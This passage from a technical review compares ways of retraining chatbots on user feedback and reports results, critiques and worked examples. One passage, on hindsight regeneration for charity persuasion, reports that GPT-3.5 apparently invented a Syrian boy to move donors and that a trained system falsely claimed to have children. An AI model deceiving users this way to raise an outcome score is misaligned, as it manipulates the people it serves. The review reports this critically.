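| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
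| Component corrections | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Flags and component corrections, through DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Every kind of feedback helped both bots, and the combination in the last row helped most. For BlenderBot 2, corrected replies did better than flags, as one might expect, since they take more work to give. But for SeeKeR, flags used through DIRECTOR beat corrected replies by 3.3 points, and even reranking beat them.

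Xu and colleagues don't explain the reversal. SeeKeR was already the better bot, so its candidates probably included a good reply more often, which would help reranking. Many of the corrected replies it learned from also fixed BlenderBot 2's mistakes rather than its own, since about 70% of the full FITS dataset came from versions of BlenderBot 2 and 25% from versions of SeeKeR. Hancock and colleagues had found a small advantage in correcting a bot's current version.

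The comparison between corrected replies and component corrections is uneven because the two models learned from different numbers of corrections. In the first round of training data, workers flagged 38,523 replies and marked 18,655 of them as bad. They wrote corrected replies for 6,601 of the bad ones and gave component corrections for the other 12,054. Shi and colleagues report that the "component corrections" model also trained on the corrected replies, which gave it nearly three times as many corrections. The gain from 40.3% to 42.0% therefore suggests that adding component corrections helps, but not that a component correction is more useful than a corrected reply. The 1.7-point gap could also easily be noise, since the researchers tested each model for significance only against the same bot without feedback.

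The breakdown of errors gives better evidence that correcting the right component helps. Bad searches fell for both models, from 11.9% of replies to 8.6% for SeeKeR and from 12.1% to 8.4% for BlenderBot 2. Bad use of the search results fell from 12.5% to 10.5% for SeeKeR but rose from 18.6% to 20.8% for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR writes out a piece of knowledge as a separate step, so a passage selected by a worker is a direct training target for that step. BlenderBot 2 has no such step, so the researchers could only train it to predict the passage as a side task.

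A travel company's support system probably works in stages too, perhaps looking up the fare rules before it answers. If it retrieved the rules for the wrong fare, correcting the lookup would fix the cause. Training on a corrected reply would instead teach the system to say that Sunday is free of charge even when the rules it retrieved contradict that.

Reward-based learning raised BlenderBot 2's share of good replies to 36.4%, but the average conversation rating fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5. The self-feeding chatbot also performed poorly when trained on its own highest-ranked replies.

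All of this feedback came from paid workers. Xu and colleagues suggest that flags or ordinary comments may work better in a public product than requests for detailed feedback.

### The second round

The evaluation conversations also served as a second round of data collection, since workers gave the retrained bots the same kinds of feedback. The researchers then retrained SeeKeR, using DIRECTOR with flags and component corrections. They measured the result by F1, which scores the word overlap between a generated reply and one written by a person. The score rose from 20.9 to 21.5 on new topics, and it also rose on the two test sets with familiar topics.

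These gains are small, and the researchers did not report a human evaluation of this model. The second training set was also much larger (70,351 bot replies against 38,523), and the dataset's totals add up only if the second set includes the first. The improvement may therefore come from more data rather than from feedback on a newer bot.

The data was also useful for a much larger model. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on the component corrections and many other dialogue datasets. Crowdworkers marked 64.8% of the fine-tuned model's replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with only a few examples in its prompt. The other datasets must account for some of that difference, but the result is some evidence that old corrections remain useful when a company replaces its model.

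Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, planning to retrain it in large batches on the data collected there. Users flagged only about 5–6% of its messages. The FITS method relied on a flag for every reply and a correction for every bad one, so it would not work with so little feedback.

### JUICER in four steps

People who won't press a button or write a better reply often still say what is wrong, because they can do it within the conversation. Xu and colleagues had trained the bot to predict these comments, as Hancock and colleagues did, but this helped less than training it on corrected replies. Shi and colleagues instead trained a separate model, the *reply corrector*, to turn each comment into the reply the bot should have given.

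In the JUICER experiments, the flags and corrections on 80% of the bot's replies in the first-round FITS training data were hidden to imitate a public deployment, but the comments were kept. This left 7,768 labelled replies, only 1,376 of which had corrections.

1. **Train two helpers.** The satisfaction classifier reads the context, the bot's reply and the user's follow-up message, and predicts a good or bad flag. The reply corrector reads the context, the bad reply and the comment, and learns to produce the worker's corrected reply.
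2. **Label the rest.** The classifier assigns a flag to each reply that lacks one.
3. **Correct the bad replies.** The corrector writes 60 candidates for each bad reply, and the classifier picks the one it scores highest. The researchers keep only the cases they consider correctable.
4. **Retrain.** The dialogue model trains on the good replies and the corrections. With DIRECTOR, the bad replies train the classifier head.

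Whether a case is correctable depends mostly on the comment. "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad reply but doesn't show the corrector how to fix it, while "That's a quick topic change! Let's continue to talk about fruit" does. To tell such comments apart, the researchers used a model that measures similarity in meaning to compare each comment with the bot's next message in the recorded conversation. A close match suggested that the bot had been able to act on the comment. This test kept about 62% of the cases.

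The corrector's output was often sensible. When the bot claimed that the English had fought the French in the Wars of the Roses, a worker commented that the search results gave a different answer, and the corrector wrote that two royal families, the Yorks and the Lancasters, had fought each other. But the corrector could follow a comment and still write something silly. After a user of BlenderBot 3 complained that a remark about a pizza expo did not explain how to make the best pizza, one suggested correction recommended fresh ingredients and added, "The best sauce is fresh basil."

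Comments helped the corrector. The word overlap between its output and the workers' own corrections was 21.4 with comments and 18.8 without. A corrector trained on all the corrections in FITS reached 23.4.

Shi and colleagues also gave the corrector extra training examples in which the bot gave a bad reply, received a comment on it, and then gave a good reply. They called these self-corrections, and without them the corrector scored only 17.1. But FITS copied workers' corrected replies into the chat as the bot's next message, and made the bot use workers' search queries. Some "self-corrections" may therefore be a worker's own sentence or owe their quality to a worker's query, and ordinary deployment logs would contain neither.

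### How good is 45.5%?

The crowdworkers' verdicts on the retrained versions of BlenderBot 2 were as follows.

| Training | Good replies (%) | Overall rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 3.09 |
| The 1,376 corrected replies | 39.4 | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9 | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5 | 3.34 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR OVERLAP | 47.8 | 3.25 |
| All FITS labels, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 3.38 |

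With labels on a fifth of the replies, JUICER with DIRECTOR came within 1.5 points of the model that had labels on all the replies. Shi and colleagues treat that model's 47.0% as roughly an upper bound and conclude that JUICER recovers most of the value of the missing labels.

That conclusion is too strong. The model in the last row had every label but no reply corrector, so it differs from JUICER in more than the amount of data. Its score isn't an upper limit either, since DIRECTOR OVERLAP scored higher. The missing labels may have added little, since BlenderBot 2 scored 39.4% with 1,376 corrected replies and 40.3% with all 6,601. JUICER also had a written comment on every bad reply, so it still drew on plenty of human effort.

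It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the corrector. Full JUICER beat a version trained without the generated corrections on the automatic measures (a word overlap of 18.5 on new topics, against 17.9), but Shi and colleagues did not report a human evaluation of that version. The benefit of the filter for correctable cases also looks doubtful. In each of three comparisons, the share of good replies was 0.5 to 2.3 points higher with the filter, but the overall rating was lower.

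Picking the highest-scoring of 60 candidates adds another risk, because some of the winners will be replies that the classifier scored too highly. The classifier accepted at least one candidate for 16,893 of the 16,989 bad replies, so it almost never rejected all 60. It also had to score the candidates without a follow-up message, usually its most useful evidence, because a newly written correction has none.

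### What changes with real users

JUICER's biggest assumption is that a comment follows every bad reply. This was true in FITS because the instructions required it. To see what happens without that rule, Shi and colleagues tested their satisfaction classifier on 923 replies that came from BlenderBot 3's public deployment and had been checked by crowdworkers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on good replies and on bad ones, so guessing scores 50%.

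| What the classifier read | FITS | BlenderBot 3's public users |
|---|---|---|
| Context and reply | 74.5% | 56.6% |
| Context, reply and follow-up message | 95.8% | 59.7% |

The follow-up message added 21 points in FITS but 3 with real users. A classifier trained on FITS only needs to distinguish a comment about a mistake from a normal continuation. Real users may not mention the mistake, in which case the follow-up message contains little evidence of it.

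Suppose that 700 of 1,000 replies are good and 300 are bad, and that the classifier is equally accurate on both. At 96% accuracy, it labels 684 replies as good, 12 of which are bad. At 60%, it labels 540 as good, 120 of which are bad, and sends the other 460 to the corrector, although 280 of those are good. JUICER would then mostly be rewriting good replies, often with no comment to guide the rewrite.

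This test is hard in one respect, because the classifier had not trained on any of BlenderBot 3's conversations. A company could label a few thousand of its own conversations and would presumably score above 60%. But Shi and colleagues did not run the whole procedure on public data, so the 45.5% applies only to conversations with paid workers who had to explain each complaint.

Retraining on real users' feedback can improve a chatbot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that *BlenderBot 3x*, the successor Meta trained on data from the public site, did better than BlenderBot 3 in human evaluations, though its conversations still had problems. Some of the site's users were hostile, which JUICER had not been designed to handle.

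### Do developers still need a trained corrector?

A large model can now write a correction when prompted with the conversation and the user's complaint, but this was not a good option for a small model in 2022. When Shi and colleagues prompted BlenderBot 2 to correct itself and then trained it on the results, its word overlap was 14.2, about the same as before (14.4), while JUICER reached 16.7. They cited earlier work on summaries in which only models as large as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could follow written feedback accurately.

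In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried the larger-model approach on logs of real conversations. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, a reply that had drawn a complaint and asked for a better one. For comparison, they also had it answer the user's original request without seeing the old reply or the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 replies of either kind.

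On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, the complaints raised scores in three of four comparisons. For example, Vicuna trained on conversations from the WildChat dataset scored 6.86 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, the complaints lowered scores in all four comparisons, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8.

Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. The same risk applies to JUICER, because the corrector sees the user's comment but the retrained bot has to reply before the user has made one. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan, the corrected reply is a vegan recipe, and the bot learns to give one to people who never asked for it.

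In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) use that example to explain why they filtered the feedback first. A model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints in their sample should apply to everyone who asks the same question. They then had two models revise the criticised replies, with and without seeing the complaint.

| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
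|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Neither model was specially trained as a corrector. Gemini fixed more problems without seeing the complaint than Qwen did with it, so a strong model no longer depends on comments as heavily as JUICER's corrector did. Even vague comments still help, though. In a separate test with planted errors, Qwen fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. JUICER's filter would have thrown out many of the vaguest comments.

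Large models therefore now write many of the corrected replies, and later methods such as RLHI train on their rewrites. These models are less reliable at the satisfaction classifier's tasks of spotting bad replies and choosing between corrections. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in full conversations, it found only 36% of the user messages that contained feedback, though newer models may well do better.

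Even a 2026 model had trouble choosing the better revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the user's problem only when it saw the complaint. They gave the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro the original request and the revisions written with and without the complaint, but not the complaint itself. In only 34% of these cases did it prefer the revision that fixed the problem. A developer who used such a judge to choose between rewrites, as JUICER used its classifier, would discard many of the corrections that depended on the user's feedback.

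One remedy is to show the judge the complaint, as the researchers did when they counted how many problems each model had fixed. The judge's verdicts agreed well with a human's on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), but much less on real users' complaints, where kappa was 0.24. The 70% and 89% in the table come from the same judge, so they are rough estimates.

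## ACT: comparing where two possible replies lead

JUICER's classifier compared replies by their text, but a reply can read well and still spoil the conversation. Suppose a customer with an outward and a return flight asks a travel company's chat system, "Can I move my flight to Sunday?" The system assumes the customer means the outward flight and replies, "Yes, at no charge." Most readers would probably prefer this to "Which flight do you mean?" But if the customer meant the return flight, and its fare allows no changes, the question would have been the better reply.

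To learn this from data, a developer has to look at what each reply leads to. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Clarify* with a method called Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT). The "action" is what a reply does, which in their experiments was either asking a clarifying question or answering. ACT simulates the rest of the conversation and uses the outcome to decide which of two replies DPO should favour.

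### How ACT builds its pairs

ACT starts with human conversations that include the right answer to each request. At every turn, the person's reply becomes the chosen reply in a preference pair. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, writes the rejected reply, which has to take the opposite action. If the person asked a question, Gemini writes a guess at the answer, and if the person answered, it writes an unnecessary question.

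Training then changes the pairs as it goes:

1. The model in training writes a fresh reply to the same context.
2. Gemini classifies the reply as a question or an answer. If the person did the opposite, the fresh reply replaces the rejected side.
3. If the action matches and the reply is a question, Gemini plays the user and responds. The two continue until the model gives an answer.
4. The software compares that answer with the right one. If it is close enough, everything from the fresh reply onward becomes the chosen side. Otherwise, it becomes the rejected side.
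5. A DPO step updates the model on the new pair.

One side of each pair is therefore on-policy data, while the other stays as the person or Gemini wrote it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a flight database. A user writes, "Show me information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft," but wants an average passenger count. In the training data, the person replying asked what information the user needed. The model has to reply with either a question or a query in SQL, the standard language for databases.

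| The model's fresh reply | What follows | Change to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A query | Nothing, because the person had asked a question | The query becomes the rejected side |
| A question | The simulated user asks for the average, but the model's query finds the maximum | The whole exchange becomes the rejected side |
| A question | The simulated user asks for the average, and the model's query finds it | The whole exchange becomes the chosen side |

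In the first row, the software never checks the query, so even a lucky guess counts as a bad reply. That seems sensible, since the same guess would fail for a user who wanted something else. The second row is less satisfactory, because the question was good and only the query was wrong, but DPO makes both less likely. The person's own question is still on the chosen side, so the model shouldn't stop asking questions altogether.

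### Results on three benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on three benchmarks with simulated users, not in a live deployment. In PACIFIC, users ask about financial tables and text, and may leave out a detail such as the year. Abg-CoQA has questions about short passages. The researchers made the third benchmark, AmbigSQL, by having Gemini turn clear database requests into vague ones. Gemini Ultra wrote a correct query for 31.2% of the vague requests, and for 77.0% when it also saw a clarifying exchange.

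They trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations from each benchmark. Each cell below gives the score after supervised fine-tuning, then after ACT.

| Benchmark | 50 conversations | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC, all requests | 61.3 / 61.9 | 60.3 / 62.0 | 63.3 / 65.7 |
| PACIFIC, after the model asked a question | 43.5 / 57.2 | 49.9 / 57.4 | 56.7 / 62.0 |
| Abg-CoQA, all requests | 64.2 / 68.8 | 69.4 / 71.4 | 66.2 / 75.1 |
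| AmbigSQL, all requests | 21.9 / 43.6 | 43.3 / 48.0 | 51.0 / 52.3 |
| AmbigSQL, after the model asked a question | 13.9 / 38.1 | 34.3 / 49.6 | 50.7 / 53.0 |

The scores measure word overlap with the right answer on PACIFIC, similarity in meaning on Abg-CoQA, and the percentage of queries with the right result on AmbigSQL.

ACT did better than supervised fine-tuning in every cell of the table. On PACIFIC, its gains were small across all requests but large after a question, and 50 conversations with ACT did about as well as 250 with supervised fine-tuning. On AmbigSQL, ACT's advantage across all requests fell from 21.7 points with 50 conversations to 1.3 with 250, and supervised fine-tuning on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1. But on Abg-CoQA, the advantage was largest with 250. Chen and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to start catching up when data is plentiful, and see ACT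 as a method for developers with few conversations.

On PACIFIC, two other ways of using DPO were worse than supervised fine-tuning at answering after a clarifying question, so contrasting just any two replies is evidently not enough. With 50 conversations, an iterative method designed for reasoning problems scored 34.4, and training the model to prefer a stronger model's replies to a weaker model's scored about 31.

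Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten example conversations in its prompt and no further training, scored 63.5 on AmbigSQL, compared with 52.3 for the smaller model trained with ACT. Both models are now old, but a company that can afford a large model may not need ACT for this kind of task.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. These are the results on PACIFIC with 50 conversations:

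| Training | Choosing when to ask (F1) | Answers after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with random actions in the pairs | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without fresh replies | 74.8 | 40.5 |
| ACT with fresh replies but no simulated conversation | 81.4 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

Simulating the conversation barely improved the choice of when to ask, but it added seven points to the score for the answers that followed. This is the best evidence that simulation helps, since the version without it already used newly generated replies and the same contrast between asking and answering.

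### A very helpful simulated user

ACT's simulated user has access to what the real user wanted. For AmbigSQL, Gemini's prompt included the target query itself. In one example that Chen and colleagues gave Gemini to imitate, a user asks, "what is the county?" and the assistant asks whether they want a list of all the counties. Instead of just saying no, the user names the campus whose county they want. With a user this helpful, a poor question works nearly as well as a good one. The evaluation used the same kind of simulated user, so some of the gain after a question may come from training with unusually helpful replies.

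Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, also used PACIFIC, but got less encouraging results with a stricter simulation. Their simulated user gave the missing information only if the model's question matched the one a person had asked. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B asked a question on 68% of the ambiguous turns, up from almost none. When it did ask, it reached the right answer only 28% of the time. In some of the failures it asked a bad question, and in others it asked a good question but still answered badly.

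Real users may also leave things out. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with ideal simulated users, then hid each sentence of the users' replies from the model with 40% probability. Its success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail customer service and from 85.5% to 74.6% on bookings. Prompting the model to expect incomplete replies made it ask five times as often when information was missing, but changed its success rate on bookings by less than two points in either direction. Standard reinforcement learning with the incomplete replies did not reliably help either.

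Questions also take up the user's time. ACT rejects a question where the person answered directly, but once the model has rightly asked one question, ACT doesn't penalize further ones. Later methods discourage extra questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) rewards accuracy, fewer turns and short answers. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one version of its assistant with impatient simulated users who stop after an unknown time, which may encourage it to ask the most valuable question first.

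### Which turn gets the credit

When a good question comes before a bad query, ACT penalizes both. The problem gets worse in longer conversations, where one mistake among ten good turns can decide the outcome. Working out how much each turn contributed is called *credit assignment*.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the same weakness. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt gets credit based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit.

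Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, compares individual turns. Before each turn, the model writes a hidden note on what the task requires, what is missing and how its last few tool calls went. The software then groups turns from different attempts at the same task if their notes describe the same situation. Suppose three attempts reach a point where the model has the destination but not the date. One asks for the date and succeeds, while the other two repeat a failed search and fail. The rewards are 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.33. Leaving aside scaling and a small discount for delay, subtracting this average gives the question a credit of +0.67 and each repeated search −0.33.

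With incomplete user replies in both training and testing, STAGPO reached 81.5% on bookings, against 74.8% for GRPO. Unlike GRPO, STAGPO began with supervised fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own dialogues, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, because another method that began the same way scored only 59.1%. Some of the gain might be noise, since three runs of one configuration in the study differed by as much as 6.1 points.

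### Hindsight regeneration: rewriting an earlier turn

ACT needs a right answer to check against, which many conversations don't have. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, studied dialogue systems for counselling and for persuading people to give to charity. Even human conversations often go badly in these tasks, so there are few good examples to imitate. They proposed that a model can more easily identify what someone should have said after reading how the other person reacted.

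The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a finished dialogue and asked for three places where the speaker could have done better, with a replacement for each. The software picked one of the three replacements at random and discarded everything after that point in the dialogue. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on real dialogues then wrote the rest of the conversation for both sides, and a prompted model scored the result. The fine-tuning was necessary because ordinary models played people who were too agreeable. To keep some of the simulated people difficult, the researchers also trained a version on the worst quarter of the dialogues.

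These new dialogues increased the dataset to five times its original size. Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on it with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of conversations. The method estimates a value for each possible reply:

value of a reply = reward now + γ · value of the best next reply

The reward is zero until the dialogue ends, and γ discounts delayed rewards. A donation at the end therefore raises the value of the last reply, which raises the value of the one before it, and so on back to the start. The trained system multiplies each option's ordinary probability by exp(α · value) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where α sets how strongly value affects the choice. Suppose a support model would ordinarily ask "Which flight?" 20% of the time and guess 80% of the time, and the values are 0.8 for asking and 0.5 for guessing.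 With α = 8, it would ask 73% of the time. The real system applies this calculation to each token instead of to whole replies.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hong and colleagues tested their system with real people, 15 for each task. In the charity task, people could donate up to $2.

| Average donation | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best human dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 |
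| Imitating the best dialogues after regeneration | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning with hindsight regeneration | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The lead over the next-best method was 21 cents with simulated users but only 5 cents with real ones, whose donations varied widely (standard deviation 75 cents). Hong and colleagues point out that half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical, which suited their system. However, GPT-3.5 simulated those users and had also helped write the training data. In counselling, the real users' distress fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the next-best method.

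A score based on outcomes is a poor measure of honesty. One improvement GPT-3.5 suggested was to tell the donor about Ahmad, a Syrian boy who could go to school thanks to donations. GPT-3.5 had probably made him up. In a published example, the trained system tells a user that it has children. A support system trained to keep customers from cancelling could learn to mislead them in similar ways.

### BOUND: correcting one step without running it

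Simulating the rest of every conversation takes a lot of computation, and the results are only as reliable as the simulation. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by judging one step at a time. It studies search agents, which answer hard questions through a series of searches, rather than dialogue systems. These agents often drift from the question, for example by dropping a date it included or pursuing a person who merely appeared in the results.

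The agent, based on Qwen3-4B, first attempts a question on its own. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then acts as a teacher and reviews the recorded steps. At each step, the teacher writes a brief listing the original target, the constraints, the confirmed evidence, what is missing and whether the search has drifted. It then judges the agent's next step and corrects that step if it finds a specific error. The teacher can't see what the step led to or whether the final answer was right.

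The final result determines how the software uses these judgements. If the attempt failed, the teacher's correction becomes the chosen step and the agent's original the rejected one. If it succeeded, the first well-supported answer becomes the chosen step, and the teacher invents an unnecessary search as the rejected one. DPO then trains the agent on the pairs. Both steps in a pair start from the same state, and the software runs neither while building the pair. The agent ran its own step during the recorded attempt, but the correction is never run, so its outcome is unknown.

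Training on 2,424 pairs raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a difficult search benchmark, from 14.9% to 29.6%. Accuracy reached 24.8% with training that imitated the teacher's complete searches, and only 21.2% without the brief. In a manual check of 50 states, 49 of the teacher's preferred steps kept to the original question. A step can keep to the question and still find nothing useful, so the benchmark gain is better evidence that the corrections work.

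A support worker's correction of the booking reply has the same form as a BOUND pair, and nobody learns how the customer would have reacted to the original. A company could have a model write such corrections from its logs, but *BOUND* reports no evidence on whether this works in conversation.

### What people still supply

| Method | From people | From models | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
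| ACT | 50–250 conversations with right answers | Rejected replies and the user's side of the simulation | Real users answer questions as helpfully as the simulated one |
| Hindsight regeneration | About 1,000 dialogues per task with a measured outcome | Better replies, new endings and their scores | The model can predict how people would have reacted |
| BOUND | 274 questions from existing datasets | 709 more questions, and the judgement and correction of each step | The teacher can spot a mistake before seeing its consequences |

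ACT can also work without human labels marking which replies are questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched the human ones on PACIFIC 98.5% of the time, and using Gemini's labels instead lowered scores on answers after a question by at most 2.5 points.

The human conversations are harder to replace. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that ACT assumes people's decisions about when to ask, their questions and their final answers are correct. On Abg-CoQA, where annotators often disagreed about which questions were ambiguous, ACT was slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning at choosing when to ask when trained on 100 or 250 conversations. Support logs could also cause errors if workers had information that the system lacks. For example, a worker who can see on screen that the customer has only one flight left to take will answer without asking.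 If the system's context doesn't include that screen, ACT will train the system to guess.

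## RLHI: rewriting replies to fit users' follow-up messages

A consumer chatbot's logs usually contain neither the correct answers that ACT needed nor the measured outcomes that hindsight regeneration used, but they do contain many messages in which users say what they want changed. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned these messages into preference pairs. The researchers, most of them at Meta, call the method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), although both versions train with DPO.

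### What users write next

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted the users' messages into five types.

| Type of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | "give me 20 ideas" for summer camp themes |
| New request | 40.4% | A question on another topic |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% | "give me 20 more make them creative" |
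| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% | "give me 20 more" |
| Praise | 1.3% | "Thank you" |

After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback, probably because people who stay that long are still trying to get one thing right.

The "with feedback" category is broad. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then asks how the world's social classes see it. The second message could be a complaint about the first answer, but it could just as well be the user's next question. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 10,000 of WildChat's follow-up messages and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no explicit feedback. RLHI's category covers 36% of messages when first requests are excluded, so perhaps half of what it treats as feedback doesn't clearly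 fault the reply.

### From complaint to preference pair

One user asked ChatGPT for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies. The reply was about 9,500 characters, probably around 1,500 words, and the user responded, "i said 2000 + word". RLHI handles an exchange like this in five steps.

1. **Replace the assistant's side.** Jin and colleagues did not want to train on ChatGPT's output. They kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, write new replies between them.
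2. **Describe the user.** A model reads the user's messages and lists up to five points about how they like replies. This list is the user's *persona*. Here it might include "expects essays to reach the stated length".
3. **Rewrite the reply.** Llama receives its essay and the user's complaint, with instructions to revise the essay without mentioning the feedback. The new version must stay safe whatever the user wants, and must not be much longer unless the user asked for that, as this one did.
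4. **Filter.** A general-purpose reward model scores both versions with the persona in its input. The software drops the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original. It also drops pairs in which the original is short or scores very badly, or the gap between the scores is more than 1, since these are signs of an unclear request.
5. **Train.** DPO raises the rewrite relative to the original.

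If the original essay scored 0.4 and the rewrite 1.1, the finished pair would be:

| Part of the pair | Contents |
|---|---|
| Context | The persona and the request for a 2,000-word essay |
| Chosen reply | The expanded essay |
| Rejected reply | Llama's first essay |

A rewrite scoring 0.2 or 1.8 would fail the filter.

The complaint is not in the context, so the model has to learn to write the longer essay before the user complains. JUICER needed a specially trained corrector for step 3, but RLHI needs only a prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) skips the rewrite and uses the same messages to train the model token by token.

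The first step can pair a complaint with a reply it doesn't fit, because the user complained about ChatGPT's essay but the rejected reply is Llama's. If Llama's essay already had 2,100 words, the complaint would be false, and the rewrite would teach the model to add padding. The reward model might catch some of these cases, but it doesn't check whether the complaint applies. A company that trains on its own system's replies would avoid the problem.

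### Learning from users who don't complain

Many requests receive no feedback. For these, RLHI's second method samples 64 replies from the model and uses the reward model to score each one based on the persona. The highest-scoring reply becomes the chosen reply in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected reply. The model keeps generating new candidates as it trains, so both replies are on-policy.

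For example, if a user's earlier chats show that they like statistics, replies with numbers should score higher. Tailoring replies makes sense because users have different preferences. In a sample of 5,000, about 50% preferred long, informative replies and 36% preferred concise ones.

But no person has judged any of the 64 replies. The user affects the choice only through a short summary, which the reward model has to interpret for a new request.

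### Results with 1,268 users

Jin and colleagues kept English-speaking users with 3 to 100 conversations and used a model to select those who gave meaningful feedback. The rewrites came from 1,268 users, most of whom contributed only a few interactions. A training set of the same size from 10 heavy users gave worse results. Peng and colleagues also found that reward models improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people.

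For the main test, the researchers held out the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original one, judging which better fitted the user's persona, which better followed instructions, and which the user would prefer overall. The first three columns below show the percentage of comparisons won. The last two show scores on standard benchmarks, which have no user history.

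| Training | Persona | Instructions | Overall | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without personas | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with personas | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

The most useful baseline, "rewrites from scratch", follows the same procedure, except that the model answers the request again without seeing its old reply or the user's complaint. Guided rewrites beat it by 5.7 points overall, 9.8 on first requests and 4.0 on later turns. The larger lead on first requests makes sense because the method teaches the model to do at once what users would otherwise have to ask for.

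But rewrites from scratch alone raised the overall score by 13.8 points, about 70% of the gain from guided rewrites. The same small model wrote both replies in each of these pairs, so the fresh answer should be no better than the old one on average. Most likely, the filtering step kept the fresh answers that the reward model scored higher, and DPO then trained the model to write more answers like them. Guiding the rewrites with users' complaints added only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the two standard benchmarks.

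Personas made the reward-based method much better at fitting the user (61.0 against 52.7). They also raised its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 73.3% to 83.4%, but the length-corrected win rates in the table are almost equal, so the model trained with personas was probably writing longer replies.

The persona scores deserve some caution because the same prompt produced the personas used in training and those given to the judge. Ten people also compared 50 replies each. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained model 72.6% of the time, and the model trained with persona-based rewards to the untrained model 74.0% of the time. They did not compare guided rewrites with rewrites from scratch, so their ratings don't show whether reading the complaints helped.

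DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, for both methods and on both kinds of test. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the rejected replies, which supervised fine-tuning ignores. Llama may also have learned little from imitating the chosen replies because it had written them itself.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in each of 10,000 solutions without saying how to fix it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users took the location of each mistake from human annotations, so they were better informed than many real users. The experiment also did not compare these rewrites with rewrites from scratch.

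### The case against learning from complaints

Liu and colleagues published less encouraging results a few months before RLHI. In their study, training on rewrites guided by complaints mostly helped on MT-Bench's short questions but hurt on WildBench's longer ones.

They also compared the guided rewrites directly with fresh answers, using conversations from LMSYS, a site where people test chatbots. A reward model given only the original request scored the rewrite higher 19% of the time. When the model was also given the user's complaint, the figure rose to 48%.

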